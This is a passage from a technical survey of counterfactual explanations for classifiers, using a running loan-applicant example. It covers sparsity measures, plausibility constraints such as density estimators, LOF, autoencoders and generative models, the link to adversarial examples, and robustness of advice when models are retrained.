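Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 21 data sets, with tree ensembles and small ReLU networks. For the tree ensembles, they also tried to list every altered record with the fewest changes, as the strict closest-world definition requires. This search had not finished after five minutes in 428 of 3,755 cases, and one completed list had 17,697 entries. Finding one conjunctive counterfactual took 2.1 seconds on average and always succeeded.

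Conjunctive counterfactuals changed an average of 1.97 features for trees and 2.06 for networks. The table compares them with three methods that return a single point:

| Model | Method | Valid results | Average features changed | Cases where the conjunctive counterfactual changed no more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | DiCE | 3,754 | 2.31 | 87.2% |
| Trees | Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.51 | 95.3% |
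| Trees | Wachter and colleagues | 3,461 | 20.59 | 100% |
| Networks | DiCE | 3,755 | 2.08 | 79.9% |
| Networks | Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.84 | 97.2% |
| Networks | Wachter and colleagues | 3,357 | 20.12 | 99.7% |

The guarantee therefore rarely requires changing more features. DiCE was about as sparse on the networks, and on one set of DNA data it changed 4.2 features on average, compared with 6.1 for the contrastive explanations. This can happen because contrastive explanations are irreducible but not necessarily the smallest. The comparison also does not account for the size of the changes, which Wachter and colleagues' method is designed to minimise and the conjunctive method is not.

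The guaranteed regions were much larger for trees than for networks. For trees, an average of 58.3% of all features were free, including some the model never used. Among the features it did use, 48.9% were free. For networks, an average of 17.4% of all features were free, and in 21.8% of cases the guarantee covered only the counterfactual itself. Choosing a counterfactual that the network classified more decisively raised the free share to 22.2% and lowered the share of such cases to 11.8%, but it probably also made some of the suggested changes larger.

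One could instead take a counterfactual from DiCE and compute an abductive explanation for it. For trees, that explanation left out at least one of the changed features in 22.6% of cases. An applicant might then read both that she should reduce her debt and that approval is guaranteed whatever her debt is.

### The Sparse Explanation Value

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, measure how few features explain a decision by comparing the person with a reference. This is a typical record, such as the average of the people in the other class. The Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) has two main versions:

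- SEV⁻ is the smallest number of the person's features that must take the reference's values to flip the prediction.
- SEV⁺ is the smallest number of the reference's features that must take the person's values to give the reference the person's class.

Suppose the reference has high income, high savings and low debt. Maria's SEV⁻ is 2, because she needs a high income and one other improvement. Her SEV⁺ is 1, because giving the reference her low income is enough for the bank to refuse it. Tom's SEV⁻ is 1 and his SEV⁺ is 2. Like the ℓ0 distance, SEV⁻ counts changed features, but each feature can only change to the reference's value, so SEV⁻ cannot be smaller than the size of the smallest contrastive explanation.

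Sun, Chen and colleagues used SEV to show that a model can use many features overall and still make decisions that depend on only a few. On German credit data, with 20 features, four standard models had an average SEV⁺ of 1.00 to 1.10 and an average SEV⁻ of 1.29 to 1.74. The researchers also trained models specifically to have a low SEV. These are the results for linear classifiers on the Adult income data:

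| Training method | Weights equal to zero | Average SEV⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty | 87.9% | 1.95 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 0.09% | 2.30 |
| Trained for low SEV⁺ | 0% | 1.00 |

The models with no zero weights had the shortest explanations, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, one of the two training methods in the last row reduces the distance from the reference to the decision boundary along each feature. If the reference is only just inside its class, almost any single change will flip its prediction, so we learn little about the person from an SEV⁺ of 1. Sun, Chen and colleagues add a penalty to keep the reference in its class, but they suggest a margin of only 0.05 in predicted probability.

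Some models had higher values, such as a boosted tree model with an average SEV⁻ of about 4 on FICO's home-loan data. On the COMPAS criminal-justice data, when explanations could not change age or sex, a linear classifier had no explanation for 34.4% of the people it rated as high risk. Training for a low SEV reduced this to 3.4%, while accuracy fell from 68% to 65%.

SEV also depends heavily on the reference. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, give the example of a 21-year-old who would need 15 years of credit history instead of three. This changes only one feature, but it would mean having had credit since age six. They suggest dividing the other class into clusters and comparing each person with the nearest cluster's centre. This makes the changes smaller but may require more of them.

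### Which properties conflict

Amgoud and Cooper define nine desirable properties of counterfactual explanations and prove that seven combinations are impossible. Every one of these combinations includes "Success", which means giving an explanation for every input. A method that never gave any explanation would satisfy the other eight. The table lists what a method cannot do if it always gives an explanation:

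| It cannot always... | Reason |
|---|---|
| give a non-empty set of values that everyone in the class has | the members may have no value in common |
| name current values such that replacing them with any others flips the class | some replacements may not work |
| name only new values that flip the class whatever the other features are | the flip may depend on a current value |
| give a non-empty set that contains only current values and only new ones | no value is both |
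| name only current values that flip the class when put into the record | the record would stay the same |
| give everyone in a class the same non-empty set of their current values | the members may have no value in common |
| give everyone in a class the same non-empty set of new values | every value may already belong to some member |

Tom's refusal illustrates the third conflict. He needs a high income to be approved, but he already has one, so it is not a new value. High savings and low debt are new, but they do not guarantee approval, because the bank would still refuse him if his income fell. A conjunctive counterfactual resolves this conflict by including his current income in the guarantee.

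Two refused applicants are enough to show three of the other conflicts. Priya has a low income, high savings and low debt, so she and Tom have no current value in common, which rules out the first and sixth rows. Priya already has every value that would be new for Tom, which rules out the last row.

The second conflict requires a feature with at least three values. Suppose a lender approves only people who have a job and ask for a medium-sized loan. The lender cannot truthfully tell an employed applicant who asks for a small loan that every other size would be approved, because it would also refuse a large one. Losing her job would not help either.

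Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including those of Wachter and colleagues and DiCE, look for new values that flip the class if everything else stays the same. Such values always exist if any input can change. The impossibility results apply to methods that must work for every model and input, so a stronger explanation may still exist for a particular person. For example, if Maria's income and savings both rose to high, she would get the loan whatever her debt.

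## Keeping the counterfactual realistic

A counterfactual can flip the prediction, change few features and still describe a person who could never exist. If the input is an image, the altered version may look exactly like the original. To prevent such results, researchers require counterfactuals to be plausible, meaning that they should resemble inputs that occur in the data. They call the region where realistic inputs lie the data manifold. Researchers measure resemblance in many ways, all of which sometimes fail.

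### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. A few stray dots around a handwritten 0 can make a neural network read it as a 5. Attackers usually look for the smallest change that flips the class, and researchers define a counterfactual in the same way.

Wachter and colleagues called the adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name", but argued that it makes a poor explanation. Attacks tend to make tiny changes to many variables, whereas people need a few changes they can understand. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they don't describe a "possible world". Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers understood that space better.

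Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. A badly chosen distance may produce a less relevant counterfactual, but it is still a counterfactual, and some adversarial attacks work on physical objects, which are clearly possible. They consider counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent and argue that the difference lies in what the features mean. For example, a person can understand a bank's explanation that her income is $5,000 too low, but not an explanation that lists slightly brighter pixels.

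Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees. He argues that an image classifier that is always right would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, because we could still find the smallest change that turns a 3 into a 9, but nobody could fool the classifier. An adversarial example must therefore be misclassified, while a counterfactual doesn't have to be. Freiesleben adds, as a less important difference, that a counterfactual should be as close as possible to the original. An attack still works from slightly farther away, but an explanation that includes an unnecessary change of gender would suggest that gender affected the decision.

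The argument about the perfect classifier is convincing, but misclassification is hard to check for loans. We can see that a 0 with dots around it is still a 0, but we don't know whether our applicant would repay if she had $14,000 in her account. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs, including unrealistic ones, have no true label.

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares the methods mathematically. For a linear classifier with weights w and score f(x), the DeepFool attack changes the input by −f(x)w/‖w‖². In the earlier example, with weights (3, 2, 1) and a score of −6, the change is 6/14 × (3, 2, 1), or about (1.29, 0.86, 0.43). The same change produces the nearest counterfactual under the ℓ2 distance.

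Wachter and colleagues' method, with the squared distance weighted by c, gives 6/(14 + c) × (3, 2, 1). As c approaches 0, this result approaches the same point. Pawelczyk and colleagues state that the two methods coincide at a particular positive weight, but in this example that weight would leave the score at −0.43, so the applicant would still be refused.

They also tested the methods on the COMPAS and Adult data, comparing how counterfactuals and attacks ranked the features by how much each method changed them. The average rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00 when both methods used gradients or both used a generative model, and as low as 0.63 when one used gradients and the other a generative model. The basic minimisation therefore doesn't rule out an adversarial result, so researchers have to add a realism term or constraint.

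### Kernel density

A kernel density estimator measures how common an input is by placing a small hill on every training record and adding up their heights:

density(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training record, αᵢ is its weight, and k is the shape of the hill, often a bell curve. The search can then favour higher density or require a minimum density.

Suppose six approved customers have balances of 10, 11, 12, 30, 40 and 50, in thousands of dollars, and the estimator places a Gaussian hill over each balance and adds up their heights. If each hill has a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the total height is 1.07 at a balance of 14 and 1.00 at 40. The estimator therefore rates 14 as more plausible than 40, even though a customer has a balance of 40 and none has 14. A minimum total height that excludes 14 would also exclude 40. The width of the hills matters too, because very narrow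 hills make only existing records plausible, while very wide ones also make values in the gaps between them plausible.

### Gaussian mixtures and convex subproblems

A Gaussian mixture uses a few large hills, one for each cluster in the data:

density(x) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ)

In this formula, πⱼ is the share of the data in cluster j, μⱼ is the cluster's centre, Σⱼ describes its spread, and N is the bell curve in several dimensions. Like kernel density, a Gaussian mixture usually makes the search non-convex, because the inputs with high enough density can form separate regions.

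Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, replace the sum with its largest term. Taking logarithms then turns the minimum density for cluster j into

(x′ − μⱼ)ᵀ Σⱼ⁻¹ (x′ − μⱼ) ≤ rⱼ

where rⱼ is a constant. This describes a solid ellipse, which is convex. They solve one problem per cluster and keep the nearest counterfactual. If the distance and the classifier's target region are also convex, each problem is easy and the result is a global optimum. The largest term is never greater than the whole sum, so every accepted input really does reach the required density under the mixture, though the method rejects some inputs that the full sum would allow.

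The applicant has an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000, and the bank approves her if twice her income plus three times her balance reaches $142,000. Suppose approved customers form two clusters, one centred on an income of $50,000 and a balance of $20,000, the other on $75,000 and $5,000, and the counterfactual must lie within a circle of radius $4,000 around one of these centres. The nearest point in the first circle under ℓ1 keeps her income the same and raises her balance to $16,000. Reaching the second circle would require a raise of about $21,100. The advice is therefore to save another $12,000, although $10,000 would be enough for approval.

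Artelt and Hammer measured this trade-off on five data sets. These are the median ℓ1 distances without and with the density constraint:

| Data | Linear classifier | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 1.80 → 4.06 | 1.19 → 4.06 |
| Handwritten digits | 36.74 → 110.10 | 36.69 → 114.78 |
| Wine | 5.19 → 49.59 | 3.92 → 66.92 |
| Breast cancer | 33.26 → 81.47 | 0.01 → 22.27 |
| House prices | 5.00 → 9.54 | 0.01 → 14.92 |

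The increases are probably large partly because the required density was strict. Artelt and Hammer set it to the median density of the training examples, so half of those examples would not have met it.

They also prove that if a classifier never makes a mistake, its plausible counterfactuals don't depend on the classifier. Every input that is realistic for the target class already receives that class, so the search only has to find the nearest such input. A weaker version of the theorem covers classifiers that are correct in the relevant region. This may explain why the two models have the same distance on Iris and similar distances on digits. The two models' counterfactual images of digits were also almost identical under the constraint. In *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2021) later added limits on what a person can change.

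### The local outlier factor on six balances

The local outlier factor (LOF) avoids a single density threshold by comparing the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. If dₖ(o) is the distance from record o to its k-th nearest record, then:

- reach(x, o) is the distance from x to o or dₖ(o), whichever is larger.
- density(x) is 1 divided by the average reach from x to its k nearest records.
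- LOF(x) is the average density of those k records divided by density(x).

A value near 1 means that x is in about as crowded an area as its neighbours, and a much higher value marks an outlier. Here are four possible balances, with the same six customers and k = 1:

| Balance | Nearest customer | Density at the balance | Density at that customer | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
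| 43 | 40 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 |
| 20.9 | 12 | 1/8.9 | 1 | 8.9 |
| 21.1 | 30 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 |

Balances of 15 and 43 are both $3,000 from the nearest customer, but only 15 looks unusual, because the customers near it are much closer together. The last two rows show a failure in which both balances are in the middle of an empty gap, yet adding $200 changes the nearest customer and cuts the score from 8.9 to 1. *DCFO* (2025), which explains why LOF flags an input as an outlier, warns that such jumps cause problems for ordinary search methods. It divides the space into regions and runs a gradient search within them.

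Exact solvers can handle the jumps but need many extra variables or constraints. DACE, a 2020 method by Kanamori and colleagues, adds a one-neighbour version of LOF to the objective as a penalty, and *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) reuses that penalty. According to *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), the size of this formulation grows with the square of the number of training records. A penalty also doesn't guarantee a realistic result.

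### Regions that contain real people

In *Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2024) instead require LOF to stay below a chosen limit. For n training records and k neighbours, this constraint adds n(k + 1) yes/no variables, or only n when k = 1. They search only part of the input space to keep the problem manageable for ReLU networks.

Each on/off pattern of the network's units corresponds to a polytope, a flat-sided region of inputs where the network is linear and the nearest counterfactual is easy to find. A large network has far too many polytopes to search, so Tsiourvas and colleagues consider only "live" ones, which contain at least one training record from the target class. In their small example, two hidden units that compute x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 divide a square of possible inputs into four polytopes, two of which are live.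 For larger networks they search only the few live polytopes whose records are closest to the factual input, and in their tests searching more than five brought little improvement.

The restriction makes the results more realistic even without LOF, though a live polytope may be large and contain only one real person. The restriction also removes the certificate for the original problem, because the nearest counterfactual may lie in a polytope with no records.

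They tested the method on networks with six layers. The table shows the results on the Adult income data with 50 units per layer:

| Method | Average ℓ2 distance | Outliers | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live polytopes | 0.36 | 35% | 4.45 |
| Live polytopes, at most two changes | 0.45 | 30% | 2.00 |
| Live polytopes, LOF limit | 0.44 | 20% | 4.30 |
| Live polytopes, both | 0.50 | 20% | 2.00 |
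| Nearest training record | 0.50 | 30% | 3.75 |
| DiCE | 0.91 | 70% | 5.00 |

Adding either the sparsity cap or the LOF limit increased the distance by about a quarter, and adding both increased it by about 40%. Sparsity and realism were therefore compatible here. Sadiku and colleagues also combine the two in S-CFE, but they reward density instead of limiting LOF.

Each percentage is based on only 20 people, so the drop from 35% to 20% represents three people. The remaining outliers had all met the LOF limit, but that limit used one neighbour, while the final test used 20, the scikit-learn default. The test also flagged 30% of the counterfactuals that were real training records, so an outlier can be unusual without being impossible. On the FICO and German credit data, the search produced no outliers even without the LOF limit, so adding it only made the counterfactuals slightly more distant.

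### Autoencoder error

Methods that rely on distances between neighbours work less well when there are many features, so *FCx* applies LOF to the short codes that an autoencoder produces. The contrastive explanation method instead penalises the difference between an input and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it:

γ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖²

An autoencoder is expected to rebuild familiar inputs well and strange ones badly, but it can rebuild some strange inputs perfectly. If every customer's income is exactly four times their balance, a simple linear autoencoder can learn this rule and compress each customer to one number. It will then make a large error on an income of $50,000 with a balance of $30,000, but none on an income of $4 million with a balance of $1 million, even if no customer is nearly that rich.

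Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, point out that the autoencoder's reconstruction error also doesn't depend on the target class. In one of their examples, a search with this penalty altered a handwritten 5 until the network classified it as a 3. The error stayed low because the image still looked like a 5.

They make the same point about a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding bedrooms alone may raise the prediction above that, and the altered house may not look unusual among houses in general. But its floor area would still be typical of cheaper houses, so Van Looveren and Klaise do not consider it a good counterfactual. However, someone who wants to understand the model may find it most useful to know that adding bedrooms is enough. If the counterfactual also increased the floor area, both changes could seem necessary.

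### Class prototypes

Van Looveren and Klaise steer the search towards a prototype, a typical example of the target class. They take the K members of the class whose codes are nearest to that of the factual input and average those codes. The search then adds a penalty

θ‖ENC(x′) − prototype‖²

where ENC is the half of the autoencoder that produces the code. Without an autoencoder, the method uses the k-th nearest training example from the class as the prototype.

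The average of the K examples can be unrealistic if they come from separate clusters, although a small K makes this less likely. Van Looveren and Klaise also find that realism often trades off against sparsity, since moving towards a typical example can require many changes.

Prototypes can make the search much faster when the model is a black box. Estimating the gradient of the classification loss for a 784-pixel image takes 1,568 predictions per step. A search guided by a prototype can drop that loss, so the classifier no longer influences its direction, and each step needs only one prediction to check whether the class has changed and the search can stop.

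### Isolation forests

An isolation forest consists of trees that split the training data at random. An unusual record tends to end up alone after fewer splits than a typical one. If H is the average number of splits for an input across the trees, with an allowance for leaves that contain several records, the anomaly score is 2^(−H/c). The constant c is about 10.2 for trees built from 256 records, so an input with H = 10.2 scores 0.5 and one with H = 5.1 scores about 0.71.

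Khouna and colleagues build a separate isolation forest for each target class and require H to reach a minimum. H is a sum over the leaves that the counterfactual reaches, so an exact solver can treat these trees much like the trees of the model being explained. They set the minimum so that 10% of the training examples would count as outliers.

They then checked how many of the nearest counterfactuals for soft-voting forests were plausible before they added the constraint:

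| Data | Plausible |
|---|---|
| Adult | 96% |
| Student performance | 90% |
| COMPAS | 82% |
| Online news | 82% |
| Phishing | 80% |
| Credit card | 70% |
| German credit | 68% |
| Spam | 50% |
| Breast cancer | 22% |
| Seeds | 18% |

These figures are for the CPCF solver. OCEAN minimises the same distance, but its figures differed by up to four percentage points, presumably because some counterfactuals tied for the smallest distance. With the constraint, both solvers reached 100% on every data set but took longer.

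The 100% figure is true by definition, because the same isolation forest was used for both the constraint and the check. A different detector might still reject some of these counterfactuals. An isolation forest splits on one feature at a time, so it can miss an odd combination of ordinary values. The figures also depend on the threshold and on which features can change. Both were different in Parmentier and Vidal's test on credit card data, where no counterfactual passed without the constraint.

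### Searching among realistic images

Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, so methods for images often search with a generative model. The model learns from many images to turn a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. If G is the generator and z is the code of the original image, the problem becomes:

minimise ‖z′ − z‖ subject to f(G(z′)) = target class

Every candidate is now an image the generator can produce, but it can still be adversarial. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that an existing attack has the same objective, provided both methods use the same generator and may change every feature. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that how we measure distance between codes still determines whether the change is meaningful. They propose a distance based on vision models that are robust to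 small disturbances.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* blames small irregularities in the classifier, which occur even among realistic images. Its method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, uses a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from images. It works as follows:

1. Train a copy of the classifier whose output changes more smoothly.
2. Add noise to the image, remove it with the diffusion model, and use the copy's gradient to decide how to alter the image. Passing the gradient back through the diffusion model suppresses unrealistic changes.
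3. Block changes that an earlier counterfactual has already used.
4. Restore the original pixels in parts of the image that do not need to change.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the original classifier's output flips.

In one illustration, a classifier stops labelling a person as blond if the hair gets darker or the person gets a beard. The beard counterfactual shows that the classifier relies on something other than hair colour. A search for a single nearest image might have found only one of these two counterfactuals.

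The smooth copy helps the search avoid meaningless changes, but it may also hide a real weakness in the original classifier. If the classifier reacts to a subtle pattern that the copy has smoothed away, nothing directs the search to change that pattern.

### Editing one component at a time

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, avoid gradients altogether. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers use as a basis for other systems. It converts an image into a list of numbers z. Their method, DiDAE, uses a dictionary of directions in this space, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as graffiti. To edit an image, it moves z along one direction v:

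z′ = z + δv

The range seen in real data limits the size of the edit, δ. A diffusion model then generates the image for z′. This method is up to 2,000 times faster than earlier ones because it takes one calculation instead of a long search.

Bender and colleagues applied DiDAE to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars on railways, using an existing dictionary of 6,144 directions. The most active direction in the images simply represented trains, which did not explain how the classifier told the two classes apart. DiDAE instead ranked directions by how often editing them changed the classifier's decision. An edit counted only if the finished image flipped the real classifier's decision and the intended component had changed.

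The top direction altered the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason for the decision. The next directions were rail tracks, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti. The images also showed that "tracks" was a misleading name, because the direction represented a central view down a track receding into the distance.

### The classifier's reasons or the generator's habits

A realistic image that changes the classifier's decision does not show which of its changes mattered. In a commonly used set of celebrity photographs, blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing heavy make-up. Bender and colleagues show that some earlier methods change hair colour and gender together. A viewer can't tell whether the classifier uses gender or the generator has learned that the two usually go together. Conversely, if a classifier relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, counterfactuals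 from a generator that cannot draw the label will never show this.

Artelt and Hammer's theorem raises the deeper problem that, if the classifier is accurate, a realistic counterfactual that turns a 3 into an 8 mainly shows how 3s differ from 8s. Two classifiers could rely on different parts of the digit yet yield the same counterfactual. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* accordingly argues that a low-quality image that reveals the features a model uses is more valuable than a beautiful one that does not.

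Changing one component and testing the finished image on the real classifier, as DiDAE does, gives better but inconclusive evidence, because the generator may also have altered something else. A stronger test is to retrain the classifier so that it no longer relies on the suspected feature. When Bender and colleagues did this for the railway tracks, average accuracy across images with and without tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the errors. The classifier had probably been using the tracks, although the improvement is small and comes from a single task.

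## When the model changes or a person acts on the explanation

A counterfactual can be close, sparse and realistic and still fail to help the person who follows it. Our applicant may need two years to save the money, and the bank may retrain its model in the meantime. Her efforts may also change other parts of her record, or raise her score without making her more likely to repay.

### Why the nearest counterfactual is fragile

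A nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary or just past it, because going farther would add distance without changing the class. The applicant earns $50,000, and the bank approves if twice the income plus three times the balance reaches $142,000. With the recommended balance of $14,000, her total is exactly $142,000. Suppose the bank retrains its model and the weight on the balance drops from 3 to 2.9. Her total is then $140,600, so the bank refuses her again, although she did what it advised. She would need to add about $480 to her balance to be approved.

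If retraining is as likely to raise her score as to lower it, a counterfactual exactly on the boundary has a 50% chance of surviving. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) found this rate in one of the tests in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, for which they trained five neural networks on each of four data sets and made 200 altered versions of each network. On breast cancer data, 50% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid after retraining from new random starting weights. Yet across the four data sets, this kind of retraining changed only 4.57% of the predictions for ordinary test records. Counterfactuals fail far more often because they lie where the old and new models are most likely to disagree.

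### Equally accurate models

Even without new data, a bank may have many models to choose from. Models with similar accuracy can disagree about individual people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. They call a set of nearly equally good models a Rashomon set. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) argue that advice based on only one of these models should not aim solely for the smallest change to a person's data. In their tests, counterfactuals close to real data required larger changes but more often remained valid under a different model.

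*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) measures how much harder it is to satisfy many models at once than to satisfy one. The test used German credit data, 24 linear models, and people rejected by at least half of the models. With the size of the change limited to 2, a person could satisfy a given model in 92.5% of cases on average. For 64.4% of people, each of the 24 models could be satisfied separately, and for 57.2% a single change satisfied all of them. Most of the drop from 92.5% to 57.2% therefore came from people whom at least one model rejected whatever change they made within the limit, and the rest came from models that required different changes. When the limit was raised to 5, a single change satisfied all 24 models for 99.7% of people.

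### The robust constraint

A robust counterfactual has to flip the decision under every model in a set F:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = target class for every f in F

Suppose each of the bank's two weights could change by up to 0.1. The least favourable weights are then 1.9 for income and 2.9 for the balance. With those weights and her current income, the applicant needs a balance of about $16,210, so she has to save about $12,210 instead of $10,000.

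If the retrained models' predictions differ too much, no input gets the desired outcome from all of them. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) relaxes the constraint so that only a chosen fraction of the models have to give that outcome.

The protection depends on which models F contains. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested APΔS, a method that checks counterfactuals against small random changes to a network's weights. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after such changes, but only 11% remained valid after the network was retrained from new starting weights. The small weight changes were a mild test, since they altered 0.95% of ordinary predictions.

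RobX was the most reliable method in this comparison, and at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals remained valid under every kind of change. It samples points around a candidate, averages the model's predicted probabilities for them, and subtracts the standard deviation. If the result is too low, RobX moves the candidate towards a training record that passes this test. Its stricter setting produced the most distant counterfactuals on every data set. On home-equity loan data, that setting increased the average distance from 0.96 to 1.37 with almost no gain in robustness.

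### ElliCE and the distance it adds

*ElliCE* bases F on the training loss, aiming to cover every model whose loss is at most ε above the best model's. Finding all of these models is usually impractical, so ElliCE approximates the set with an ellipsoid around the best weights θ. The ellipsoid's shape depends on the Hessian matrix H, which describes how fast the loss rises as the weights move in each direction. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the loss rises quickly and wide in directions where the data barely constrain the weights.

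For a linear model, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives x′ is

θᵀx′ − √(2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′)

ElliCE requires this score to reach the approval threshold, so one constraint replaces infinitely many. With a linear model and the ℓ2 distance, the problem remains convex.

Suppose the data determine the applicant's income weight to within 0.02 and her balance weight to within 0.1. With a balance of $14,000, the square root is √((0.02 × 50)² + (0.1 × 14)²) ≈ 1.72, in thousands of dollars. The least favourable model therefore gives her a total of about $140,280, which is too low. She needs a balance of about $14,590, or $590 more than in the nearest counterfactual.

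The paper proves that, for linear models, a larger ε means a more distant counterfactual, apart from trivial cases. Its experiments compared ElliCE with other robust methods, including T:Rex, a successor to RobX. A counterfactual counted as robust only if every model in the test set accepted it. These are the results for small neural networks on FICO's home-loan data, with the average ℓ2 distance after the semicolon:

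| How the researchers produced the test models | ElliCE | T:Rex |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with new random seeds | 100%; 3.53 | 83%; 3.12 |
| Random noise in the weights (dropout) | 100%; 4.91 | 1%; 3.07 |
| Small adversarial changes to the weights | 100%; 5.06 | 0%; 2.77 |

In all three tests on diabetes data, ElliCE's counterfactuals were both more robust than T:Rex's and closer to the original input, so ElliCE was not always the more distant method. The comparison includes no ordinary nearest counterfactual, so it doesn't show the full extra distance that robustness requires.

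For neural networks, the ellipsoid covers only the last layer's weights, with the earlier layers held fixed. Real retraining changes every layer, so the formal guarantee doesn't extend to it, although ElliCE did well in the retraining tests.

### Models nobody tested

A bank could instead train 12 networks and look for the nearest input that all of them approve. Jabbari tried this and then tested the resulting counterfactuals on 50 new networks. Between 0% and 2% of the counterfactuals passed all 50, depending on the data set and the limit on the change. The nearest input that all 12 networks approve lies on or very near the boundary of at least one of them, so it has the same weakness as an ordinary nearest counterfactual.

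Jabbari's own algorithm, ORPM, sets a limit on the total change and makes the least favourable model's score as high as possible within it. In each round, it finds a good change for a weighted mix of the models, then increases the weight of those that respond worst. This table compares ORPM with ElliCE for linear models, at the larger of the two limits shown for each data set:

| Data | ORPM, 24 known models | ORPM, 50 new models | ElliCE, 24 known models | ElliCE, 50 new models |
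|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 100% | 99% | 25.5% | 27% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 97% | 96% | 73.5% | 74% |
| COMPAS | 94% | 72.5% | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99% |

ORPM was clearly better on the first two data sets, but it failed completely on Give Me Some Credit, showing that it is risky to check only known models. The new models came from the same kind of ellipsoid that ElliCE uses, which probably helped ElliCE.

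### Sharing the cost with the bank

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, object that robust methods make the applicant bear the consequences of the bank's freedom to change its model. They prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, advice becomes more robust as it directs applicants into regions where favourable outcomes dominate the data. These regions usually reflect the majority group. In most of the data sets they studied, more robust advice was associated with larger differences between groups in the burden of refusals and the changes needed to reverse them.

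One proposal is for the bank to train several equally good models and deploy the one that keeps the most advice valid. If a random model would accept the applicant's new record with probability p, at least one of k models drawn independently will accept it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.5 and five models, this is about 97%.

That calculation covers one person, but the bank has to use the same model for everyone, and a model that keeps one applicant's advice valid may invalidate another's. In the experiments, choosing among ten models still preserved more advice than picking one at random, and choosing among 100 preserved even more. The gains were largest when a moderate share of the advice was already valid.

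### What CONFEX guarantees

Even if the bank never replaces its model, the model can also be wrong about the altered record. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The method measures the model's errors on held-out records and uses them to set a cutoff for including a label. With a target of 90%, the set contains the true label for at least 90% of new records on average, provided that they come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. CONFEX requires a counterfactual's set to contain only the target class.

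A single cutoff for the whole input space doesn't work well, because the optimiser picks points that don't follow the distribution of the held-out records. The practical version of CONFEX therefore divides the input space into small boxes and calculates a separate cutoff for each. It also rejects points too far from the middle of the held-out records in their box. The 90% guarantee then applies within each box.

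The 90% guarantee applies to the true labels of new people who fall in the box. A retrained model may still reject the applicant, and fewer than 90% of the accepted counterfactuals may have the right label. Suppose a box contains 100 people, and the prediction sets for ten of them contain only "will repay". If all ten default but the other 90 sets contain the true label, coverage is still 90%, even though all ten "will repay" predictions are wrong.

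For neural networks on California housing data, CONFEX's counterfactuals were on average 0.21 away from the original input, compared with 0.02 for an exact search for the nearest counterfactual. But their realism score was 0.72 rather than 0.38, and they were over 99% less sensitive to small changes in the input. These figures are for the box size that gave the most realistic results.

### Similar people, different advice

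Suppose a bank approves loans of at most 9 years or at least 13. The nearest counterfactual for someone who requests 10.9 years is a 9-year loan, but for someone who requests 11.1 years it is a 13-year loan. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) identifies inputs between two boundaries as a source of this instability. It proposes giving people a varied set of counterfactuals, which could show both applicants both options.

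The two applicants get opposite advice, but each needs a change of 1.9 years. If the solver is exact and two people face the same constraints, the sizes of their required changes differ by at most the distance between them, because either could first move to the other's record and then follow the other's advice. Their counterfactuals can be much farther apart. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the gap between the counterfactuals is at most twice the distance between the people plus twice the distance from one of them to their counterfactual. Here that limit is 4.2 years, and the actual gap is 4.

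Linear models are much more stable. Adding noise with a variance of 1 to each of d features moves the input by an expected squared distance of d. Artelt and colleagues show that the nearest counterfactual under ℓ2 moves by d − 1 on the same measure.

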